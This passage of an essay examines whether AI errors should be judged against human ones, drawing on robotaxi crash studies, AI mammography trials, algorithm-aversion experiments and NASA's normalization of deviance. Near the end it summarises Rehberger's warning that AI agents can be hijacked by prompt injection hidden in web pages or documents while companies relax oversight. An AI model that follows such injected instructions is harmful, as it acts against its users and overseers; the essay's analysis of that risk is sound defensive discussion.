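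The evidence supports a weaker version of Schneier and Sanders's argument. AI mistakes are less alien and less evenly scattered than they suggest, but they occur in different enough places from human mistakes that people using checks designed for human work will look in some of the wrong places. Schneier and Sanders propose asking a model the same question in several different ways, which should help with mistakes the model makes only some of the time but will not help with those it makes every time.

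### Driving

Driving is the best-measured case, partly because a crash is an error that the car's safeguards, its remote assistants and other road users all failed to catch in time. Crash counts measure these undetected errors directly, so researchers don't need a separate estimate of the detection rate.

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a study of robotaxi crashes between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles in four cities, against 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's rate, 68% lower than the human one, comes from 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). With 64 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, so chance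 does not explain the gap.

The gap varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though that figure is based on few miles.

The main difficulty was that the two sets of records counted different things. People fail to report about half of all crashes to the police, and about a third of those that injure someone, but companies with self-driving cars had to report even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the description of each of 736 robotaxi crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

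The same crash can be judged reportable or not, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this inconsistency may explain the small gap in San Francisco. Overall, though, the method probably understates Waymo's advantage, because Teoh and colleagues kept every robotaxi crash that a reasonable person would have reported, while many drivers don't report theirs.

The result also applies only to Waymo. The researchers found another 70 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, Zoox and other companies, but those companies had not disclosed their mileage, so nobody could calculate their crash rates. The study therefore does not show that self-driving cars in general are safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

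Waymo published its own update in September 2026, covering more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 compared with the 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

How much these percentages mean depends on the benchmark. Waymo builds it from state police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The 95% figure for serious injuries doesn't include the correction.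 Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Such choices can change where Waymo appears to outperform people most. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles, but in the IIHS study San Francisco had the smallest gap of the three cities. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and different kinds of crash.

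The human group in Waymo's benchmark is everyone who drives locally, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is the right group for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace a typical mile of local driving. The comparison cannot show that a robotaxi drives as well as a sober, attentive person or a professional taxi driver, because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. After the collision in Santa Monica, Waymo used a different standard, comparing its car with a "fully attentive human driver". Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's bodily injury claims over 25 million miles were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of people in recent cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

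Deaths remain too rare to compare directly. CleanTechnica (2025) gives a rate of about one death per 100 million miles for human drivers. At that rate, people would cause two or three deaths over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven so far. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would, by chance, cause no deaths over that distance about one time in fifteen, and at most one death about a quarter of the time. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately.

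The serious-injury figures are the best indirect evidence. If robotaxis have 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, they could kill as many people as human drivers do only if their remaining crashes were much deadlier, which is possible but unlikely. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the company's simulation is.

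Volume matters here, as it does in the claims office. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall, which understates its case. Its injury crash rate is 82% below the human rate, so robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

These figures don't show how much safer than people robotaxis ought to be, and Waymo relies on a separate review to decide whether its cars are safe enough. The figures also don't apply to other roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Within those limits, the comparison with human drivers is largely sound.

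### Medicine: testing an arrangement or testing ability

Medicine has a similarly direct test, a randomised trial that compared two complete ways of working. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system rated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest risk.

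AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that it cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Cancers found between screenings are the trial's closest measure of undetected errors. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. For this result and the detection percentages both to be correct, AI-supported screening must have found more cancers in total. Some of the additional cancers may have grown so slowly that they would not have caused symptoms before the next screening, or perhaps ever. Severity therefore matters here too, and the detection percentages alone probably make the benefit look larger than it was.

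The trial still counts against the view that less human checking must mean more harm. Radiologists read far less, and there was no sign that more cancers were missed. But a radiologist still read every mammogram. The researchers also followed the women long enough to count the cancers that the radiologists and the AI together had missed, instead of assuming the result from evidence that the AI was as good as a radiologist.

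Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, reported a much larger gap between AI and people. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

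Both sides had the same task and the same cases, so this is good evidence of diagnostic ability. It is weaker evidence about harm, because no patient received treatment and the harm from a wrong diagnosis couldn't be measured. Generalists are also a debatable comparison for the hardest cases, which a hospital would normally refer to specialists.

A test of ability also doesn't measure how well physicians and AI work together. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, but most of that advantage disappeared when physicians used the model. In a more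 recent trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews, physicians with AI did outperform those with conventional resources, but not clearly the AI alone.

The order in which the clinician and the model give their opinions may matter. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from one of these collaborative trials. When the model answered after the clinician, its answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital that had tested the model and its clinicians separately might wrongly have expected two independent opinions.

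### What a fair comparison requires

The claims manager could make his comparison fair, but he would need to meet five conditions.

An error-rate comparison is fair only if the AI and the people do **the same task**. Clerks who summarize claims may also call hospitals about missing pages or notice that two claims describe the same accident. An AI that only writes the summaries can match the clerks' error rate while the office loses this other work, which nobody had thought to measure.

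For a fair comparison, staff and the AI should summarise the same files, chosen at random from the office's real work. Otherwise the AI may get tidy typed files while the staff get handwritten ones. Using the same files also shows whether the staff and the AI make errors on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues propose sorting cases into four groups: both right, only the AI wrong, only the person wrong, and both wrong. In their worked example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the audit both are wrong in 1.5%. The hospital therefore can't count on the clinician and the model to catch each other's errors as often as they would if the errors were independent.

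Such audits need to be large. If one side errs on 1% of summaries and the other on 2%, the office would need roughly 2,300 summaries from each for a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if the errors are correlated. The overlap in errors is even harder to measure. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass their proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

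**The same checking.** The manager can compare unchecked AI summaries with unchecked staff summaries, or the errors that remain after each has gone through its usual check, but he shouldn't mix the two. He should also count errors the same way on both sides. If the staff's 2% includes only mistakes that a checker caught, and the checker caught 80% of all mistakes, their true error rate was 2.5%. Comparing that 2% with a full audit of the AI would hold the AI to a stricter count, as the early reporting rules did to robotaxis.

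A fair comparison needs a named human group. "People" might mean an office's average clerk, its best one, or a temp on a first day. The most useful group is whoever would do the work if the AI did not. The choice of group can change the result. Microsoft's claim that its speech recognition matched people did not hold against IBM's more accurate transcribers.

**Severity.** The office should add up the harm from undetected errors, and look at the worst month as well as the average one. A system with fewer errors can still be the worse choice if more of them omit a medical report, or if they all happen at once.

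A comparison that meets all five conditions still applies only to one version of the AI, used in one way. Amoei and colleagues would require a new audit after any material change to the model. They warn that a model can become more accurate on average but less useful alongside people if its remaining errors shift towards cases that people also get wrong.

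## How people judge the same mistake by a person and by a machine

If comparing AI mistakes to human ones leads people to check AI less, it probably does so partly by making AI errors seem more forgivable. But many people, like the hospital staff and the Swedish women, hold a mistake against a machine more than they would against a person. The claims manager's reply therefore has to overcome that harshness before it can make them lenient.

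### Losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err

The term algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three, participants played a business school's admissions officer and used real data on past applicants, such as test scores and essay quality, to predict how each had later ranked among classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next predictions or a person's, which were their own in four experiments and a stranger's in the fifth.

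Before choosing, each participant saw how well the model had predicted, how well the person had, both or neither. The model was better in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. Seeing the person's worse results did not significantly reduce how often participants chose the person.

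Participants who saw both sets of results watched people err too. In 82% of cases (610 of 741) they saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing human errors did not seem to make the model's errors more forgivable, since these participants had about as much confidence in the model as those who saw only its results. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 2.63 out of 5 among those who saw both and 2.49 among those who saw only the model. In the other three experiments that had both groups, the averages differed by 0.05 or less. None of these differences was statistically significant.

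This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the human comparison excuses AI errors, though Dietvorst and colleagues did not design the experiments to test it. In most of them the human errors were the participants' own, which people may discount, but the result was the same in the experiment with a stranger's predictions. Seeing a series of errors also differs from hearing a manager say that errors are normal, because the manager's remark conveys what the organisation will tolerate.

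Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the person still bet on the person, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

The admissions model predicted poorly, though better than the forecasters it was compared with. Participants earned $1 for each of ten predictions that fell within five percentiles of the truth, and in the first experiment the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, so fewer than a fifth of its predictions were that close. An AI that gets 98% of claim summaries right makes far fewer errors for people to hold against it. The participants also could not check any prediction before betting on it. Someone who refuses to use an algorithm cannot overrely on it, but a claims checker whose employer has already chosen the AI cannot refuse.

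Algorithm aversion cost these participants money, because a person's predictions would have earned them only $1.38. In other settings some of the harshness may be reasonable, because one error by a model is more likely than one error by a clerk to mean that other files are wrong too. Dietvorst and colleagues note that earlier writers had proposed several explanations for the aversion, including the belief that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes.

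### Limits of algorithm aversion

People do not distrust algorithms from the outset. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is compatible with the 2015 experiments, where participants who had not seen the model perform also had more confidence in its predictions than in the human ones, but lost that preference once they saw it err.

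People also tolerate an algorithm's errors better if they have some control over the result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes three studies in which people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A claims checker who can edit any of the AI's summaries has this control, so she may find its mistakes easier to accept than a claimant does, even if she never edits one.

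Human errors also reduce trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated university adviser. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. The error was always corrected before the schedule was final, but participants still trusted that adviser less and were less willing to return. When an AI assistant caught the error, trust in the assistant did not rise. The experiment had no version in which the AI made the error, so it can't show whether people would have judged the AI or the adviser more harshly. But it does support Courtney Nash's objection that people don't simply forgive human error.

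People may judge humans and machines alike when unfairness seems deliberate. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments in which more than 6,000 participants gave up their own money to punish unfair treatment. They punished machines just as often as humans. An unfair split of money is not a mistake, though, and people may react differently to a missed cancer.

### Apologies and excuses

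Experiments on apologies are useful because an apology, like a comparison with human mistakes, comes after an error and leaves the system unchanged. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of a research paper, describes two such experiments. Some participants estimated weights and others scored attractiveness, with advice from either an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate estimates and then one that was badly wrong.

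When the adviser made a mistake and apologised, participants' weight of advice (how far they moved toward the adviser's answer) fell by 0.45 if the adviser was an AI and by 0.34 if it was human. Their stated confidence in the advice showed no such difference, so a questionnaire about confidence would not have revealed that they treated the AI more harshly.

Saying sorry did not restore reliance on the AI. In the weight task, an apology helped when it blamed something outside the AI, for example that the information fed into it had not included similar images. This worked better than admitting the AI's own limitations, and better for the AI than for the human expert. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) cites a similar finding, that machine-like agents regain trust better by pointing to external causes.

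So people can become more willing to rely on an AI after hearing a reason not to blame it, even though its accuracy has not changed. If the reason is false, or the fault remains, the extra reliance is unwarranted. Someone who says that people are no better is offering a different sort of excuse, because they admit that the AI was at fault. The apology experiments do not show whether this excuse would also increase reliance.

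Explanations also affect whether people keep using a system. TU Dortmund describes an experiment in which conversational AI agents responded to a simulated failure in different ways. The 261 participants regained trust to a similar degree after human-like responses, such as apologies, and after explanations of how the system had reached its result, but they went on using the system more after the explanations. In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people generally preferred apologies that explained the error to formulaic or sympathetic ones. A claims manager who wanted to keep the AI in use might do better to explain why it left out a medical report than to say that people make mistakes too. An accurate explanation would also help the checker know where to look.

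### When the algorithm is the usual method

Perhaps people judge algorithms harshly because algorithms are new. If so, people should become more lenient as AI becomes normal, even if nobody compares its mistakes with human ones. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this in two studies with 594 and 605 Americans recruited online.

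In the first study, participants read about a state commission that was reviewing college admissions. The usual screening method was a human officer for some participants and a computer program for others. The college had used that method for ten years, about 85% of colleges used it, and replacing it would take a lot of time and resources. To test either the officer or the program, the commission mixed the applications of 30 students who had failed to graduate into a set of 100 and asked for those 30 to be picked out. Whichever one took the test missed 16. Tariq and colleagues varied who made the error independently of which method was usual, so there were four versions of the story, each read by about 150 participants.

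The second study had the same design but a different story, in which a human analyst or a program missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

Participants rated, from 1 to 6, how serious the error was and how concerned the commission or company should be about continuing to use the person or algorithm that had made it. The two ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one severity score. Participants also recommended using either people or algorithms for the next five years.

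| | Study 1, people usual | Study 1, algorithm usual | Study 2, people usual | Study 2, algorithm usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the person's error | 4.23 | 4.60 | 4.68 | 4.93 |
| Severity of the algorithm's error | 5.01 | 4.91 | 5.36 | 5.16 |
| Gap in severity | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Recommended people after a person erred | 55% | 18% | 48% | 7% |
| Recommended algorithms after an algorithm erred | 11% | 19% | 6% | 31% |

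The gap in severity shrank by more than half in both studies, but Study 2 offers more support than Study 1 for the idea that people become lenient towards whatever they are used to. In Study 1, 0.37 of the 0.47-point change came from harsher ratings of the person. Ratings of the algorithm fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. In Study 2, the person's score rose by 0.25 and the algorithm's fell by 0.20, and the spread of the ratings suggests that chance doesn't explain the algorithm's fall. People still considered the algorithm's error very serious, however, rating it 5.16 on a six-point scale, down from 5.36.

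Whether the algorithm was the usual method affected participants' recommendations much more than their judgments of severity. In Study 2, participants were five times as likely to recommend an algorithm that had erred if it was the usual method. Even then, 69% recommended people instead, as did 81% in Study 1. Participants were also less willing to keep the usual method after an error when it was an algorithm than when it was a person. Their average rating for keeping it was 3.62 out of 6 for the admissions officer and 3.03 for the admissions program. In the loudspeaker study, the averages were 3.54 for the person and 2.77 for the algorithm.

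These results suggest that an organisation could become attached to an AI system while still taking its errors seriously. After ten years of using AI summaries, the claims office might still consider it a serious error to miss a medical report, yet be reluctant to go back to staff who would miss reports as often.

The harsher view of people could also discourage checking. Suppose the checker replaces a correct AI summary with a wrong one of her own. If the AI is the usual method, her colleagues may ask why she interfered, but an AI error she left alone would attract less attention. Tariq and colleagues give a reason to expect this, since people tend to forgive harm from inaction more than harm from action, and staying with the usual method feels like inaction. Similarly, when Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes asked people to imagine regret, using AI added less regret in firms where it was the norm.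 A checker who anticipated such blame might stop overriding the AI even if nobody had become more lenient towards it. Neither study measured overrides, so this is an inference.

The scenarios were invented, and the participants had nothing at stake and no experience of either method. The researchers did not preregister the studies by publicly committing to their analysis before collecting the data. They also presented the ten years, the 85% and the difficulty of replacement together, so we cannot tell which of these had the effect. Participants may sensibly have assumed that a method most colleges had used for years worked well apart from this test. In the stories, the two methods missed 53% and 40% of their targets, so the results may not apply to an AI that gets one summary in fifty wrong.

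Participants learned that the algorithm was the usual method. They did not learn that humans make mistakes too, which is what executives and writers tend to say when they defend AI in public. Someone might accept an AI's mistakes because everyone uses it, without comparing it with people, or might agree that people make mistakes too and still see the AI as out of place.

### The voice in which advice comes

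Whether people accept or question a wrong answer may also depend on who seems to endorse it. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied this with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers, all women, support mothers and young children in their villages, often with little supervision.

The researchers made mock-ups of four chatbots that gave the same advice but presented it differently. When asked when a baby should have the tuberculosis vaccine, one chatbot answered only that it was due at birth. Another said that 84% of health workers in the area gave it at birth. A third attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow health worker, and the fourth cited Health Department guidelines. Each health worker in the study compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the ones she preferred. She then read four exchanges,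 some with wrong advice, and said whether she would follow each answer. Half the questions had a clear answer in the official protocol. The other half involved conflicts between the protocol and local circumstances, such as a family's resistance to a hospital birth.

| Voice | Times preferred, out of 61 | Followed correct advice (clear / difficult questions) | Followed wrong advice (clear / difficult questions) |
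|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 82% / 86% | 56% / 53% |
| What most colleagues do | 36 | 87% / 71% | 57% / 80% |
| A colleague's story | 53 | 75% / 94% | 90% / 100% |
| Health Department | 11 | 90% / 89% | 9% / 7% |

The workers liked the colleague's story best and were worst at spotting errors in it. They liked the official voice least, yet they rejected nearly all of its wrong advice and followed nearly all of its correct advice. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, rather than generally suspicious of anything official.

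Each percentage is based on only 11 to 21 answers. The 9%, for example, is one acceptance out of 11. Across both kinds of question, workers accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers in the colleague's voice and 2 of 25 in the department's. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact rates are uncertain. The workers also only said what they would do after reading a static picture of a chat, and none had used a chatbot of this kind before.

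In interviews, workers said the friendly voice felt like a colleague confirming what they already did. One was confused by the advice but accepted it because it had supposedly come from another health worker, and she thought it might be an update she had missed. With the official voice, by contrast, a worker who knew the right answer said, "I slowed down and compared."

Tone may not be the whole explanation, because the voices also made different claims. The workers' official training let them recognise a guideline that the department would never have issued, but they could not use it to rule out that a colleague had once stopped counselling a reluctant family. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that believing the colleague may reflect reasonable trust between coworkers rather than blind deference.

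The study did not include the comparison with human mistakes, but it shows that a message can lead people to accept more wrong advice even if it contains no new evidence that the advice is right. It also gives a reason to be careful with reassurance that people like. A colleague's friendly remark that everyone slips up sometimes may be more likely to stop people from checking than a formal statement from management, although the experiment did not test remarks about errors.

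### How much safer people want self-driving cars to be

People also expect machines to be safer when they say in advance how much risk they would accept. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered about self-driving cars and others about cars with human drivers. For equal shares of each group to accept the risk, self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about one hundredth of the current level.

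After reviewing a 2020 experiment by Liu and colleagues, Rafe and Das (2026) similarly conclude in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* that matching human drivers' safety is "far from sufficient" for the public to accept self-driving cars. An AI driver that erred as often as people do would therefore fall short of the standard many people say they want, even if its maker pointed out that people crash too.

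Whether Waymo's robotaxis meet the four-to-five-fold standard depends on the measure. By the company's own count, they have between five and six times fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, while the IIHS study found about three times fewer police-reportable crashes. Neither figure exactly matches the traffic risk people had in mind when they answered the survey. The level of safety people demand in a survey may also differ from the level they accept when offered a cheap ride.

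Rafe and Das discuss two explanations for these demands. Nees (2019) found that most people consider themselves better drivers than average. Hearing that a car is safer than the average driver will not reassure them. Similarly, a checker in the claims office who thinks she is more careful than her colleagues may agree that people make mistakes but exclude herself. Shariff and colleagues (2021) point to algorithm aversion and greater moral outrage when machines cause harm. They also suggest that people prefer a human to be in control during a crash even if the outcome is the same.

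Rafe and Das come close to the human comparison by asking whether people who think badly of human drivers think better of AI ones. They used a nationally representative 2024 survey of Americans. Among people with similar general attitudes to AI, those more worried about speeding, phone use and drunk driving in their community rated AI's driving ability, relative to people's, slightly more favourably. But the more worried people were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which went with lower ratings of its driving, so the two tendencies almost cancelled out.

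Overall, then, respondents who noticed human error were hardly more favourable to AI. The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show what effect changing people's minds about human drivers would have. The survey question was also about who drives better, and a respondent could believe that AI does without excusing the crashes it causes.

### From harsh judgement to careful checking

None of the experiments described here had people read that humans make mistakes too and then judge an AI's error. Such an experiment would need a comparison group that heard a different excuse, because any excuse might make people judge the error more mildly. Blaming outside causes, for example, also made people rely on an AI again. The experiment would also need to directly measure how much people check the AI's work, because their opinions of an error don't always predict what they do next. In the apology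 experiments, reliance on the AI fell further than reliance on the human expert, but confidence did not. In Tariq and colleagues' studies, recommendations changed far more than severity ratings.

People who judge AI harshly don't necessarily check it well, either. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in which education experts reviewed recommended grades for student work. All the experts saw the same recommendations, but some believed an AI had produced them and others believed a human grader had. Those who thought they were supervising an AI were less deferential and tended to compensate more when a recommendation seemed too harsh, but their interventions made the grading less fair, with a 22% larger "equity gap".

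Algorithm aversion also depends on people finding out about errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every prediction, which rarely happens at work. A claims checker who starts reading only one AI summary in four will find about a quarter as many errors, and so will have less reason to distrust the AI, even though more errors go uncaught.

Algorithm aversion and automation bias can exist in the same person. Someone who checks an AI's summaries may hold every error she notices against the AI more than she would against a clerk, and still approve wrong summaries that look normal. Her harshness would make her check more only if something, such as complaints from claimants or an independent audit, kept showing her what she had missed.

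## How organisations come to accept a known fault

An organisation can tolerate errors that most of its staff would judge harshly, because its standard for acceptable errors depends on procedures as well as opinions. Diane Vaughan called the loosening of such a standard the normalization of deviance, and her study of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known account of it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

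### Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets to stop hot gas escaping. NASA had not expected the gas to erode the rings, but when boosters came back with eroded rings, it investigated, made small fixes and carried on flying. Vaughan at first took this for misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her as saying it had looked like the work of "amoral, calculating managers". But in the National Archives she found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had followed it consistently.

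The procedure ran in a cycle:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. NASA officially acknowledged it.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

In the third step, engineers compared the new damage with the damage the last review had accepted instead of with the original design, so each acceptance became the standard for the next review. By 1986 NASA was accepting a much greater risk than it would have in 1977, although nobody had proposed relaxing the standard that far.

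NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the same pattern in this fault and the one that destroyed Challenger. After the first incident of each kind, engineers concluded that the design could tolerate the damage. They then took further damage as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. The Board compared their stock of accepted experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger deviations. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter containing this analysis, so it extends her theory to a second case but does not test it independently.

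A shuttle flight in January 1985 shows how an organisation can discount a warning. The shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights of unprecedented cold. Hot gas eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second, its backup, so the joint had nearly failed. Engineers realised that they needed data on how cold affected the rings. But the erosion was within the range that NASA had already accepted, the backup was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida, so the work stayed a low priority. When the cold returned a year later, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. They did not have enough data to persuade NASA, their own managers overruled them, and the launch went ahead at 36°F.

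NASA had checks that might have stopped this. Before each launch, a four-level Flight Readiness Review allowed specialists to challenge every risk assessment. But Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the upper levels depended on the project engineers for information and ended up ratifying the engineers' conclusions. The signs of danger were also hard to read, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. And because staff had followed all the rules, they believed they had done everything possible for safety. An inspector who looks only for broken rules can easily miss an organisation's gradual acceptance of a fault.

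### What 24 safe flights could show

Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle mission, as the launch commentary in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* confirms. The previous 24 had all returned safely, which strengthened NASA's belief that the shuttle was ready for routine service. But 24 flights are weak evidence of safety. If every flight has the same risk of loss, *p*, and the flights are independent:

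chance of 24 safe flights = (1 − p)²⁴

If the risk of loss were 11.7% per flight, a fleet would have a 5% chance of completing 24 flights safely. By the usual 95% standard, a record of 24 safe flights therefore could not rule out a risk of nearly 12%, or about one loss in every eight or nine flights. If the risk were 4%, the chance of 24 safe flights would be 38%. The true risk may have been even lower, but the record was too short to show that.

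The calculation also makes the record look better than it was, because it treats all flights as alike. Safe flights in warm weather were poor evidence about a launch at 36°F. The eroded rings were more informative because they showed how close a joint had come to failing, but NASA treated them as engineering data that justified further flights.

In the claims office, the strength of a clean record depends on what the office counts. If an auditor compares 10,000 summaries with their files and finds that none omits a medical report, the true rate of omission is probably below 0.03%. Two years without a lawsuit over a missing report is much weaker evidence, because it covers only 24 months and the risk of a lawsuit could still be nearly 12% a month. The office's failures are also easier to miss than NASA's loss of a shuttle, since a claimant who receives too little because the AI left out a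 report may never find out.

### The same steps in the claims office

Suppose the office has a written rule that checkers must catch every missing medical report before anyone decides the claim. An audit finds ten that got through in a month. The manager reports them to head office, which orders a review. The reviewer finds that no claimant has complained and that staff used to leave out reports about as often, so head office accepts the result and keeps using the AI. The next quarter's audit finds 12, which the reviewer considers close to the ten already accepted. If each quarterly review allows a rise of a fifth over the last accepted figure, ten can become 21 in a year even though no reviewer approved a large increase.

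The manager compares the AI with people when formally accepting the fault. NASA's engineers had to produce an analysis, even if a poor one, of why the damage was tolerable. The manager can skip the analysis by saying that people make mistakes too. That reply is also short enough to be repeated unchanged to senior managers, who hear that the AI does no worse than staff did and never see the files.

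The comparison also replaces the rule that checkers must catch errors with a rule that the AI must not make more errors than staff did. An office can satisfy the new rule without any checking, because the rule limits the error rate but does not set a minimum for the share of errors caught.

A human baseline could also prevent drift if the office measured it once and kept it as a limit. A 2% limit would stay at 2% even if a reviewer had accepted a 2.4% error rate last quarter. NASA had a fixed reference in its original design, but its reviewers stopped using it. The claims office loses this protection if the manager says only that people make mistakes too, because that is true at any error rate. The baseline also becomes harder to verify as the staff who used to write summaries leave.

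How often real offices reason this way is unknown. The reply may also be a pretext. An office with a backlog has a reason to check less, whatever its managers think of human error, much as NASA was under pressure to keep to its launch schedule.

### Rehberger's warning about AI agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, systems that take actions such as running commands or sending files. He argued that companies treat model output as reliable even though models do not consistently follow instructions. Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". The presidential commission on Challenger had used almost the same words about NASA. It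 thought the agency had taken growing risks "because they got away with it the last time".

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) endorsed Rehberger's essay and quoted its central passages. They describe a general pattern in the industry but do not name a company that relaxed a particular rule or estimate how many have. Willison, a programmer who had long worried about prompt injection, wondered whether anyone would care about it before it caused an economic loss big enough to make headlines. The lack of such a loss fits Rehberger's account, in which drift has no bad consequences until a disaster, but we would also expect it if the risk were small.

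A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than it was for the shuttle, because an attacker, unlike cold weather, can hold back until agents have access to something valuable. However, the companies Rehberger describes relax their oversight because of past success. He does not suggest that they do so because people make mistakes too, so his argument supports the idea that oversight loosens, but not that comparing AI with humans is a cause.

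### Where the analogy is weak

Erosion surprised NASA's engineers, so the first eroded ring departed from their design. Companies that buy AI systems expect errors from the start, and an expected error is not deviance in Vaughan's sense. Damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles is a closer match. NASA expected launch and re-entry to damage the tiles and budgeted for replacements before the first flight. That was sensible, but it made a new danger easy to misread. When foam began to hit the tiles, NASA treated the damage as part of an existing maintenance problem. The Board described that judgement as "based on experience, not on a thorough hazard analysis". The claims office could make the same mistake if it budgeted for date slips and then treated missing medical reports as part of the same problem.

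Many organisations probably have no written limit on AI errors either. An office without a limit has no standard to drift from, and what looks like drift may be its first attempt to set one. The office could still end up with 200 undetected errors a month, but Vaughan's theory would not explain how that happened.

Accepting a risk can also be a reasonable response to experience. An office might go through much the same steps as NASA and cut back its checks because audits show they now cost more than they save. NASA's decisions were worse because it understood so little about the risks. Its engineers knew what was happening to the seals but not why, and before Columbia nobody had tested what foam would do to the front edge of the wing.

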